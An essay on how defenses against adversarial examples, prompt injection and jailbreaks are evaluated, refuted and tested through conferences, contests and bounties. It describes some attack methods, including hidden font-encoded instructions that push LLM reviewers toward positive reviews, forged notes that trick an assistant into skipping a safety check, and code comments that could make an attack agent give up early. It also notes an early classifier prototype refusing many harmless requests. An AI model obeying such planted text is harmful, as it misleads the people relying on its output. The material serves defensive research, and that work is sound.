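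Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses and found that fixed attacks often made them look much better than they were. PIGuard, a filter that detects planted instructions, blocked every fixed attack on an assistant that used GPT-4o-mini, but adapted attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Five defenses had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that model, and AutoDojo got past all of them except Progent, which restricts the actions an assistant may take. Attacks worked far better when the user let a document determine what the assistant should do, so the results also depend on the choice of test tasks.

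*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar result with an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. It tested nine defense setups with more than 20,000 attacks. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only setup that did not fail used ordinary program code to check the model's answers for secrets before the user saw them. That setup leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

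### What does a failed attack prove?

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defense works when the attacker is more capable. For example, if 80 of 100 defenses are breakable and a tool breaks 40% of those 80, it breaks 32 and leaves 68, of which 48 are still breakable. A defense that survives then has a 71% chance of being breakable, compared with 80% before the test. If the tool broke 90% of the breakable defenses, 28 would survive, 8 of them breakable, and the chance would fall to 29%.

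A conference would therefore need to know how often its tool misses a real weakness. It could estimate this by planting weaknesses in copies of the submitted defenses, as Zimmermann and colleagues do, and counting how many the agent finds. The estimate would be too optimistic if the planted weaknesses were easier to find than natural ones. Old, well-known defenses are also poor tests, because a model's training data may include descriptions of successful attacks on them. *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes a benchmark built from code newer than the model's training data, at an estimated cost of $50 to $200 for a full run.

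Authors already use automatic attackers to support their own claims. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) proposes a defense against forged notes that mislead an assistant into treating a safety check as already done. An AI attacker failed in all 300 attempts on each of three models, and the paper gives an upper limit of 1.3% for the success rate. This is reasonable, since an attacker that succeeded 1.3% of the time would have only about a 2% chance of failing 300 times in a row. But the limit applies only to that attacker, which had adapted to a rival defense instead of the proposed one. It was given the rival's warning signs and told when the rival had caught it.

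*APEX* (2026), by contrast, left a failed attack out of its main stress tests. The attack, AutoDojo, had done little better than the original attacks on a standard set of assistant tasks, which the paper judged to be too little pressure on the defense. The paper was right not to present this result as strong evidence of robustness. But authors have a lot of freedom in such decisions, and others might have reported the same result as proof that their defense withstands adaptive attacks.

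It would help to agree before a test on how to interpret its results. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for defenses that restrict an assistant's actions. Its protocol specifies what to measure and assumes an attacker who knows the defense's rules. If attacks almost never succeed even after strong optimization, the paper would count that as evidence that these defenses are better than earlier ones. If the defenses fail, it would conclude that the published figures did not measure security.

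The results also depend on the attacker's search budget and the choice of scenarios. The attacker in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gets at most 10 rounds to adapt to each defense, so its failure to break one is weak evidence that the defense would hold against someone with a month to spare. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a secret in 30 of 60 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 3. When the attacker invoked a made-up authority instead, the attack succeeded in 26 of 60 attempts against Gemini and in none against Opus. Testing only one of these scenarios would have made one of the models look far safer than it was.

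### A flaw that a stronger attack would not reveal

Sometimes the attack is good enough, but the experiment gives the defense information it would not have in real use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails, which are filters that check a request before a model answers it. When a protected system refuses a harmful request, either the guardrail or the model itself may be responsible, but most papers report only the combined refusals.

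Zhang and colleagues separated the two by counting how often the guardrail's standard refusal message appeared. They tested one text guardrail on two models that accept both text and pictures, with 100 requests in each setting. When they put the harmful request in a picture, the guardrail couldn't read it and produced none of the refusals. When they gave the guardrail a request disguised in text, it produced 41–45% of the refusals. When they gave it the original request instead, it produced 99%, and attacks on the system succeeded 1% of the time.

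Some published experiments give the guardrail the undisguised request, which a real guardrail would never receive because the attacker would not send it. One defense uses captions to recheck requests that come with pictures. Its largest measured benefit with the undisguised request was a 63-point drop in attack success. With the text an attacker would send, the drop was 3 points and no longer statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had collected some of these results on different days, which may have affected the comparison. When they repeated four of the cases with both methods at the same time, the benefit measured with the undisguised request was still 23 to 49 points too large.

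A cleverer disguise would not have exposed the mistake, because the guardrail would still have read the original, undisguised request. An agent searching for better disguises inside the same test program would have failed for the same reason, making the defense look even stronger. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the defense's released code, which had only one field for both the attacker's text and the original request. They found the same limitation in four other test programs and in the benchmark itself, so researchers could make the mistake by faithfully copying the standard code.

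A reviewer could compare the text the attacker sends with the text the defense receives. Counting the guardrail's refusals separately from the model's also takes little work, because researchers can use responses they have already saved. Neither check shows whether the whole system is safe. A model may refuse nearly all harmful requests without the guardrail's help, so the system is safe but the defense contributes little to that safety.

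### How could a conference use these tools?

The strictest option would be for the conference to reject any defense that the tool breaks. That is reasonable if a person confirms that the attack stays within the threat model and the agent has not altered the defense. A low score on the binarization test would be weaker grounds for rejection, because some attacks that broke defenses also failed it. Authors would also learn which tool the conference uses and could design defenses to stop that particular tool. Readers might take acceptance as proof of robustness. *Claudini* avoids part of this problem by calling automatic attacks a minimum that every new defense should survive.

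A warning to reviewers would be easier to introduce. The conference would run the tool and give reviewers the attack code, the altered inputs and a record of what the agent tried. A human expert could then concentrate on the suspicious cases. In the March 2025 preprint, the computing for an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, which would come to roughly $150 to $1,100 for 300 papers. Newer agents that work for longer may cost far more, and someone has to get the code running first. The conference would also need a private system if, like ACM CCS, it forbids reviewers to upload submissions to public AI services.

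Conferences could also let authors run the tool before the deadline. Authors could then find mistakes before they had to defend a paper to reviewers, and nobody would have to reject a paper based on the tool's output. However, authors might keep adjusting their defense until the tool failed to break it, then report only the last run. To prevent this, the conference could keep a record of every run and attach it to the submission.

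All of these uses become riskier if text in the paper can manipulate the tool examining it. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models review 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. They then altered a font in each paper so that a person saw an ordinary copyright notice but the model read a hidden instruction to write a positive review. In many cases this raised a low-scoring paper to a rating good enough for acceptance, although some models were much easier to fool than others. Many of the models scored papers too high even without hidden instructions. On a ten-point scale, for example, Llama 3.3 70B rated the NeurIPS papers an average of 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did.

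An agent that attacks code is harder to fool in one respect, because checking the altered inputs would expose a false claim of success. But a comment hidden in the code might lead the agent to give up early or try only weak attacks, and its failure would look like any other. Conferences could remove comments and documentation before the agent starts, though it may need some of them to run the code. They could also plant a weakness in the submission and see whether the agent still finds it.

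Conferences have begun to regulate AI in ordinary reviewing. Li and colleagues report that one of ICML 2026's two policies allows reviewers to use language models that protect confidentiality, and that ICLR 2026 treats hidden instructions to a model as research misconduct. No conference appears to run attack agents on submitted defenses or require the binarization test, so authors currently decide whether to use such tools and which results to report.

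## How would a conference track for refutations work?

No form of review will stop every weak defense, so researchers also need a way to correct the ones that conferences publish. At present, someone who breaks a defense can submit the attack as an ordinary paper, leave a public comment or write a blog post. In a position paper published at NeurIPS in 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR add a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where reviewers would judge such work under separate rules.

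### What the track would accept

A submission would re-examine research that a machine-learning conference has already published. It could report that the results cannot be reproduced, but Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately chose a broader name than "Reproducibility". An experiment may give the same numbers every time and still not support the paper's conclusion if it relies on an unrealistic assumption or a weak test. Many broken defenses have this problem. For example, rerunning PixelDefend's original attack would probably have confirmed its figure.

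Several of the proposal's examples come from security and privacy, though its scope is much wider. One is an award-winning ICML 2022 paper that claimed a technique for condensing training data also protected privacy. Carlini and two co-authors replied that the technique was no more private than a naive alternative, and that the paper's proof relied on assumptions stronger than its conclusion. Another is InstaHide, a privacy method whose claims Carlini considered too vague to refute.

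Reviewers would apply four criteria:

- *Correct:* the methods are sound, and reviewers can check the evidence for themselves.
- *Substantive:* the submission challenges a central claim, method or assumption, and does more than point out small slips or argue about who deserves credit.
- *Constructive:* it helps to correct the record or guide later work, and it criticizes the research, not the researchers.
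- *Significant:* the criticized work is influential, and the criticism changes what the field believes.

The last criterion would exclude many broken defenses. Few people cite the average defense paper, and breaking its defense rarely changes anyone's view of the field. Focusing on influential papers may be the best use of reviewers' time, but it would leave most weak defenses uncorrected.

Authors could also submit criticism of their own published work. This partly answers Carlini's complaint that researchers gain nothing by breaking their own defenses. However, a researcher who broke a defense before publishing it would still have nothing to submit, but could get two papers by publishing it first and refuting it later. Conferences would therefore need to reward unpublished failures too. NeurIPS has taken a step in this direction by recognizing negative results as a category of contribution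 at its 2026 meeting, according to FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026*.

The criticized authors would take part in the review. Reviewers would check that these authors knew of the objections and had a proper chance to answer them, possibly over several rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest inviting them to participate "in a unique capacity" but don't define that role. Whether they could influence the decision or only reply matters a lot, because they have an interest in seeing the refutation rejected. Reviewers might have to give up anonymity, since the evidence may include public exchanges between the two sides.

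After accepting a refutation, the conference would link the original paper to it, much as a journal attaches a correction. Anyone who looked up the defense would see that someone had broken it. A conference can easily add such links on its own website. But if NeurIPS published a refutation of an ICLR paper, ICLR would have to agree to add the link, and copies of the paper on other sites would still lack it.

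Schaeffer and colleagues model their proposal on NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track. Researchers used to submit such work to the main track, where the usual criteria did not suit it. NeurIPS received few of these papers, concluded that the incentives were too weak and created a separate track in 2021. The 2026 meeting has an Evaluations & Datasets Track with a similar scope, so NeurIPS can evidently sustain a new track. But dataset papers don't usually dispute other researchers' work, so the precedent offers little guidance on handling disputes.

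### Do existing routes suffice?

One objection is that main tracks already accept refutations. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a 2021 paper that won an award for showing that many reported advances in deep reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error, were not improvements. Major conferences have also published refutations of defenses by Athalye and colleagues (ICML 2018), Tramèr and colleagues (NeurIPS 2020), and Zimmermann and colleagues (NeurIPS 2022).

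But each of those papers examined many defenses at once. An attack on a single defense is harder to present as new research, because attackers can usually rely on known techniques. Carlini posted his attacks on Sabre and AI-Guardian himself. Schaeffer and colleagues add that reviewers are often indifferent to the criticized paper and occasionally have ties to its authors. They cite one researcher who had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers even at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that explicitly invites reproducibility studies. They don't report how many refutations the conferences receive or reject, and they say they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because there is little peer-reviewed evidence.

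ICLR lets researchers comment publicly on papers through OpenReview, its reviewing website. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that few people see these comments and that they carry little weight. Schaeffer posted one accusing researchers of suppressing contrary evidence in an ICLR 2025 submission. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, then rejected the paper, but others at the conference overruled the decision and selected the paper for special attention. This is one side's account of the dispute, and it suggests that the area chair saw the comment, so low visibility can't explain the outcome.

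Blogs and social media are faster, but nobody independent checks the criticism, and the better-known party may win the argument. Some researchers don't write up their findings. One discovered that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned rival method, but he described this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. Conferences have begun to give blog posts more standing. ICLR has a 2026 track that selects submitted posts, which its organizers justify by citing crises in reproducibility and reviewing.

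A respected venue doesn't guarantee attention either. The online journal *Distill* published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, and the critique has only 2% as many citations as the original. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the journal's low profile, but a short reply to a famous paper would probably get far fewer citations than the original wherever it was published. Linking to the critique from the original paper might help more than publishing it somewhere more prestigious.

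The case for a refutations track is strongest for attacks on single defenses, which are too routine for a main track but still matter to anyone who relies on the defense. A track could also attract trivial complaints or attacks on rivals. Schaeffer and colleagues would rely on their criteria and on replies from the original authors to prevent this. That should work fairly well for robustness claims, because reviewers can verify a successful attack by measurement. Disputes about assumptions or originality are harder to settle and could more easily become hostile.

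### When the refutation is wrong

Critics also make mistakes, as they did with *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). This defense makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, has many layers of the network each predict a label, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. When its designers altered pictures to fool the model, people could see features of the wrong label in the changes, which suggested that the model relied on the same features as people do. The defense also kept much of its accuracy under AutoAttack.

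Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, disputed the result in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They found that the original evaluation failed the binarization test, scoring only 60%. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, which gave them more useful gradients, and used the resulting adversarial examples as a starting point for attacking the full defense. Robust accuracy fell to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with a hundred labels instead of ten.

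But the code contained an error. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each pixel value was supposed to stay within 8 steps of the original picture. Instead, each round allowed another 8 steps from wherever the previous round had finished:

*largest change after n rounds ≈ 8n steps, or up to 160 steps after 20 rounds*

Fort (2025) describes how he found the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He wrote his own version of the attack, tracked the size of the changes and could not reproduce the results. He then read the critics' code. In one of the pictures it produced, the largest change was about 83 steps, which is easily visible. The critics' first author confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr apologized publicly two days later.

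The critics corrected the attack and changed the title, which had called the defense "not robust", to a more neutral one. The table gives accuracy on models the critics trained with the defense's published code.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Critics' first attack, with the error | 4% | 1% |
| Critics' corrected attack | 11% | 14% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 1% |

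The corrected attack still shows that the AutoAttack figures were far too high. It no longer shows that the defense is worthless, because 14% on CIFAR-100 is well above chance. Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the model but called the figure preliminary, and a better attack could lower it.

Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of possible labels, and most people made the same mistakes as the model, such as taking a house for a road. Two pictures are weak evidence, and the defense was supposed to withstand any change of up to 8 steps, so these attacks did disprove its claim. His objection is to the threat model, which most papers on small pictures also use.

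Schaeffer and colleagues cite the case as a reason to review refutations carefully, and write that the critics discovered the error themselves. Fort says he found it and they confirmed it. Fort's version supports the proposal more strongly, because it shows what criticized authors can contribute if they get the attack code. Reviewers could also have caught the error by comparing the altered pictures with the originals.

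A track would probably not have stopped the wrong figures from circulating, since researchers usually post their papers online before review. The informal correction took only a few weeks, less time than most conferences need to review a paper. But it depended on both sides cooperating. Fort could read the critics' private code, and the critics promptly admitted the mistake. Carlini's dispute over Sabre went much less smoothly.

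Public comments also helped here. Three other researchers, including Croce and Hein, used OpenReview to describe a similar attack at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues credit them in footnotes, but a reader who finds only the original defense paper will see neither criticism unless someone adds a link.

### Does publishing already favor attacks?

Youqian Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field already rewards attacks more than defenses. An attack that succeeds once, under favorable conditions, can make a good paper, while reviewers expect a defense to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much slower or less accurate. If that is right, a refutation track would add to the imbalance by giving researchers another place to publish attacks and another reason to fear publishing defenses.

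Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of research on AI security and privacy. After duplicates were removed, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

These ratios depend heavily on which reviews are in the sample. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.40 to 1. A review of attacks on models that the attacker can only query accounts for 172 of the attack papers and 5 of the defense papers, and without it the ratio falls to 1.10. If a review of certified defenses is left out instead, the ratio rises to 1.92. Youqian Zhang acknowledges that the count reflects what the reviews cite, not everything the field produced.

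"Attack" also has a broad meaning in this count, which includes methods for copying a model or finding out whether a particular person's data was used to train it, even when the model had no defense. The field could publish many new attacks of these kinds and still leave most published defenses unchallenged.

The ratio of attack to defense papers also differs between conferences. Among the cited papers, IEEE S&P published three attack papers for every defense paper, and ACM CCS published almost two. The ratio was 0.82 at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR, so defense papers were slightly more common at the three conferences where Schaeffer and colleagues want a refutation track. So security conferences could favor new attacks while machine-learning conferences undervalue refutations.

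Neither side has strong evidence about incentives, because neither knows what the conferences rejected. Schaeffer and colleagues describe individual disputes in detail, but they cannot say how common such disputes are. Youqian Zhang has numbers, but attack papers might outnumber defense papers because attacks are easier to produce. Zhang also considers whether a young field needs to discover threats before it can defend against them, and replies that the gap opened around 2016 and persisted as the field grew.

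Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers and doesn't propose a particular remedy. Conferences could publish careful attacks that fail as well as those that succeed. Sound defenses would then get independent support, and attackers would get a paper either way. Failed attacks don't obviously fit in a track for "refutations", but they might fit in a reproducibility track.

### What NeurIPS adopted

NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for 2026, and its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this as an experiment. Machine-learning researcher Joelle Pineau started the challenge at ICLR 2018 by inviting people to choose a published paper and try to reproduce it. NeurIPS's announcement of the track, *MLRC 2026*, presents it as the next step in the challenge's own growth and does not mention the proposal for a refutation track.

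TMLR does most of the reviewing. Researchers must first get their paper accepted there, with a certificate marking it as a reproducibility study. The challenge's committee then checks whether it suits the track. Researchers whose papers are chosen will present them at NeurIPS in Sydney in December, but the papers will not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Confirmations and failed reproductions are both welcome, so a careful but unsuccessful attack on a defense might qualify.

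A successful attack might also qualify, because the call covers tests of whether published claims hold in general, as long as reproducibility is the paper's central focus. A researcher could rerun a defense's original evaluation, confirm its figures and then use an adaptive attack to show that the claim of robustness is false. A paper that accepted all the results and disputed only an assumption or a proof would fit less well, though Schaeffer and colleagues specifically want to include such papers.

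NeurIPS also limits the track to studies of papers published since 2025 in leading machine-learning conferences and journals. That excludes attacks on AI-Guardian and Sabre, and perhaps on any paper from a security conference. Neither the call nor the announcement provides for the original authors to take part in the review or for their paper to link to the new one.

It is too early to say whether anyone has used the track to test a defense. NeurIPS scheduled author notifications for 7 October 2026, and no list of accepted papers seems to be public yet. In June, TMLR (2026) gave its reproducibility certificate to a paper about planting a hidden weakness in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. But that paper is mainly about an attack, and the certificate only allows the committee to consider it.

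## Do prizes and open contests expose weak defenses?

A refutation track would reward a successful attack with a publication. Other researchers have offered money, dinner (in one case) or a place on a leaderboard. A prize can attract people who have no interest in writing papers, and it can reward attacks that are too routine to publish. But if nobody wins it, readers have to work out whether the defense is strong or few people tried to break it.

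### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed plan. Defenders would build a classifier that tells birds from bicycles. The researchers chose this task because people find it easy and existing models could already do it perfectly on ordinary pictures. The classifier could answer "bird", answer "bicycle" or abstain. A single confident mistake, such as calling a clear picture of a bird a bicycle, would break the defense.

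Attackers could submit any picture of a bird or bicycle, including new photographs, composites and realistic computer renderings. Most contests start from a labeled picture and limit how far an attacker may change it, so the right answer is known in advance. In this contest, at least three people would judge each picture, and it would count only if all of them were certain that it showed one kind of object and not the other. The object would also have to be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half the picture.

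Because a classifier that always abstained would never make a mistake, each defense had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures and make no errors on the ones it labeled. It could abstain on anything else, including every picture an attacker sent. A new defense also had to withstand all the adversarial examples that earlier attackers had submitted, and its code had to be readable. Attackers would get that code, the training code and the trained model, which made the contest fully white-box.

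The organizers would divide the prize money equally between attackers and defenders but had not decided how much to offer. Every few weeks, a review board would "stake" promising defenses by offering a small prize to the first team to break each one. Teams that broke the same defense in the same week would share its prize. The organizers would publish each week's attacks so that everyone could check the pictures and later defenders could learn from them. The first staked defense to survive for 90 days would win the defenders' half of the pool.

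The board would give preference to defenses from peer-reviewed venues, and could stake a prominent conference paper's defense even if its code was hard to run. A team could also put up the stake for its own defense. It would lose the money to whoever broke the defense and get it back if nobody did. This would give the team a reason to attack its own work first. For example, a team that staked $1,000 on a defense with a 50% chance of surviving would lose $500 on average, leaving aside its chance of winning the main prize.

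Most defense papers claim only that a model withstands small changes to a picture, so an unusual photograph could win the contest's prize without refuting such a paper. This made the contest better suited to encouraging a new and more ambitious kind of defense than to checking published papers.

### Did the contest ever start?

Brown and colleagues wanted to start with a warm-up in which defenses would face three fixed attacks. Two made small changes to pixel values, and the third rotated and shifted the picture. When Google announced the project in September 2018, Brown and Olsson promised in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018) to launch the full contest, with prizes, once entrants could "conclusively beat" the fixed attacks.

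The researchers knew this was a poor test. To show the problem, they wrote a worthless defense a few lines long that completely stopped both pixel attacks. It added random noise to the picture and rounded the model's confidence in each label to 0 or 1. One attack worked by following the boundary between two labels, and the noise kept moving that boundary. The other measured slight changes in the model's confidence, which the rounding hid.

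The two pixel attacks reduced one unprotected model's accuracy to 1.6% and 4%. By January 2019, an entry by Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li had scored at least 95% against every attack. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% against all of them. According to the project's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organizers are verifying this result and preparing to launch the contest.

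According to a copy of that page in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the note dates from April 2020 and the code was last changed in September 2020. In December 2025, another directory, Good First Issue, still gave the same date for the last change under *unrestricted adversarial examples*. There seems to be no announcement that the organizers confirmed the result, opened the contest or paid a prize. Entrants had apparently met the warm-up's requirements, so the lack of a good enough defense does not explain why the project stopped.

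### The 2017 and 2018 competitions

Two earlier contests were completed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the one Google Brain organized for the 2017 NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS. Teams submitted 107 defenses, 91 attacks meant to cause any wrong label and 65 meant to cause a particular one. The organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret pictures, allowing changes of between 4 and 16 steps per pixel value, and then tested every defense on the altered pictures.

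The attackers could not see the defenses or test pictures on them, so they had to produce pictures that would fool as many unknown models as possible. NeurIPS offered no cash prizes, but the best entrants could give a talk or present a poster.

Each defense's score was its average accuracy across all the attacks. The winner, from a team at Tsinghua University, scored 95.3%, but one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. The defense that did best against its most damaging attack kept 53.6% accuracy but ranked 24th because its average was 87.2%.

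The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted towards the average. If one of them cut a defense's accuracy from 95% to 12%, the average would fall by less than 0.6 percentage points:

*(95 − 12) ÷ 145 ≈ 0.57*

This is a poor way to judge security, because a real attacker would use the attack that works. Even the 53.6% figure was too generous, because it did not take the worst result for each picture across all the attacks.

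The winning defense cleaned each picture with a second network before classifying it. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), its designers had trained that network on the output of 14 attacks, which prepared it well for similar attacks in the contest. About six months after the contest closed, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) concluded that the method was not robust. *CAAD 2018* (2018) notes that white-box attacks defeated both this method and the second-placed team's, which randomly resized pictures, although both had withstood the contest's attacks.

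The competition did more for attack research. The best attack fooled the defenses 78% of the time on average, compared with 35% for the best attack the organizers supplied. The same Tsinghua team built the winning attack and won all three parts of the contest. Kurakin and colleagues say such competitions are less conclusive than a proof but more realistic than a test by the defense's own designers, because independent teams have a reason to win.

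The next year's contest gave attackers more information. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, argued that it is much easier to defend against general-purpose attacks than against attacks on a particular model. The contest let each attack query a model up to 1,000 times per picture, but the model returned only its predicted label. Models had to give the same answer each time they received the same picture, which ruled out defenses that relied on randomness.

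The scoring was stricter too. For each picture, the organizers took the smallest change that any of the five best attacks had used to fool the model. A defense's score was the median of these changes, so a single strong attack could lower it sharply. The organizers also planned to choose the five best attacks again every two weeks so that attackers and defenders could respond to each other.

AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* lists $15,000 in cloud-computing credits as prizes, with $250 going to each of the top 20 teams in each of three tracks. The organizers had $65,000 in donated computing to run the entries. A team could win credits based on the standings on 28 September, about a month before the final deadline.

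The winning defense was a model trained to resist altered pictures with the method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Attackers had to make changes 11.41% larger, on average, to fool it than to fool the runner-up. This ranking is better evidence than the 2017 one because the attacks could respond to each model. Still, 1,000 queries that return only a label reveal far less about a model than white-box access does, and teams had to publish their code only for the final scoring. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the attack that came second in its track, reports that the methods behind most of the defenses were still unpublished when it was written.

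### Challenges from a defense's own authors

The designers of a defense can also invite attacks on it. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT set up the *MNIST Adversarial Examples Challenge* for a model they had trained on adversarial examples. They published the code but at first kept the trained model's internal values secret, then released them later. The reward was a place on a public leaderboard.

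While the values were secret, the best attack left the model with about 93% accuracy. With full access, attackers eventually got it down to about 88%, only slightly below the 89% that Madry and colleagues reported. This is good evidence for their claim, because anyone could try an attack and measure its effect exactly. But the leaderboard did not record how long people spent on attacks that failed. Attackers solved a similar challenge that InstaHide's designers set for their privacy method.

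Few authors issue such a challenge, so Carlini made an offer that covered other people's defenses. In his 2024 essay about Sabre, he promised to buy dinner for anyone who broke a newly accepted defense and sent him the attack before he had published his own. The paper had to be mainly about defending against adversarial examples and appear at one of the four leading security conferences, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS, USENIX Security or NDSS. He added that he would probably still buy dinner for anyone who sent a good attack after his.

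Carlini has not recorded a winner on the page where he offered the dinner. The lack of a recorded winner is weak evidence about the defenses those conferences have accepted since, because someone may have claimed the dinner privately or broken a defense without asking for it. Entrants also had to compete with Carlini, who had by then broken more than 30 published defenses. The offer is mainly useful for putting beginners in touch with an expert who wants to see their work.

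### Bounties for jailbreaks

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and AI developers now do the same for jailbreaks. One of the best-documented cases is Anthropic's test of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check a user's requests and the model's answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

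Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report on a first bounty for breaking a prototype defense. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got detailed answers to all ten of the contest's forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, an average of about 16 hours each, and none of them found one.

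The prototype also refused many harmless requests, which made it impractical. Anthropic built a version that refused far fewer and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, in a contest with eight questions. Two days after the start, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 exchanges, and estimated that participants spent 3,700 hours in total. Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

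The unclaimed prize in the first test therefore gave no assurance that the second system was secure, even though both had the same name and basic method. The public contest shows that a bounty can expose a real weakness within days, once the developer tests a version that people might actually use. It is unclear from the comparison whether the contest succeeded because the filter was weaker or because different people took part.

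In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic reports another 1,700 hours of human testing on a newer and cheaper system. The testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. These figures are more useful than saying only that the system survived a bounty, but they come from the company that sells the model. Nasr and colleagues also used a paid contest, among other methods, in their independent study of twelve defenses.

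### What does an unclaimed prize show?

Suppose that a defense has a weakness and that each serious attempt has a probability *p* of finding it. If *n* attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a weakness, 3 attempts will all miss it 73% of the time, while 20 attempts will all miss it only 12% of the time. The table shows the corresponding figures for weaknesses that are harder to find.

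| Chance of success per attempt | All 3 fail | All 20 fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 12% | less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 86% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 97% | 82% | 37% |

As with automatic attacks, the chance that a surviving defense is weak also depends on how common weak defenses are. Suppose 80% of defenses have a weakness that each attempt has a 10% chance of finding, and the other 20% have none. A defense that survives 3 attempts then has a 74% chance of being weak, and one that survives 20 has a 33% chance.

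A prize that goes unclaimed for 90 days is hard to interpret unless the organizers report how hard people tried to win it. The number of people who registered is a poor measure of this, since many may have given up after a few minutes. Organizers could publish the number of people who made a serious attempt, the hours they spent, their experience and the kinds of attack they tried. The hours would usually be estimates, but even rough figures would help readers tell a contest with 3 serious attempts from one with 20.

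The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which they often are not. If 20 teams all run the same public attack program with the same settings, they have made roughly one attempt. If that program has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all 20 teams fail is about 90%, not the 12% expected from independent attempts. Contestants who share ideas online may also repeat one another's failures, although they may combine partial successes into a working attack. A few teams using different methods can therefore provide better evidence than many teams using the same one.

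Attackers who fail have little reason to write down what they did, because most prizes pay only for success. An organizer could pay a few experienced people a fixed fee for a documented attempt and add a bonus for breaking the defense. The organizer would have to pay the fee even if every attack failed, but readers would then know which attacks the defense had withstood.

### Who should set the terms?

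The 2017 competition attracted 107 defense submissions without offering cash, so contests don't always need prize money. But those teams had a chance at a talk and a publication, and many wanted to test their own defenses. Breaking someone else's defense for a private bounty brings less recognition. An attacker who has a 10% chance of winning $15,000 and expects to work for 40 hours can expect to earn an average of $37.50 an hour, or less if someone else may win first. Many skilled security researchers could earn more elsewhere.

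**Secrecy.** Brown and colleagues planned to publish every attack, which is harmless when an attack can at worst make a model misidentify a bicycle. But developers have good reason to withhold the details of a working jailbreak for questions about weapons until they have fixed the problem. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its ChatGPT agent's safeguards on biology and chemistry, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such terms are a problem for other researchers if they also conceal that a break occurred. A developer could release the number of successful attacks, their severity and the version they affected without publishing the attacks.

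Contest organizers have usually barred themselves from winning. Brown and colleagues also wanted to limit each team to ten attacks a day and accept them only from people who had already posted a research paper or successfully applied to the review board. These limits would have kept the human judges' work manageable, but the paper requirement favored academics, and some of the best jailbreakers have never written a paper. Developers who admit only approved applicants can keep dangerous material away from strangers, but they also reduce the variety of attacks.

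A computer can decide whether an attack counts as a break when the rules limit changes to pixel values. The bird-or-bicycle contest needed human judges, so defenders could appeal if they thought a picture was ambiguous. The review board could overrule the judges but had to explain publicly why. Before awarding the main prize, it would also re-examine every picture the judges had rejected, in case one was a valid attack.

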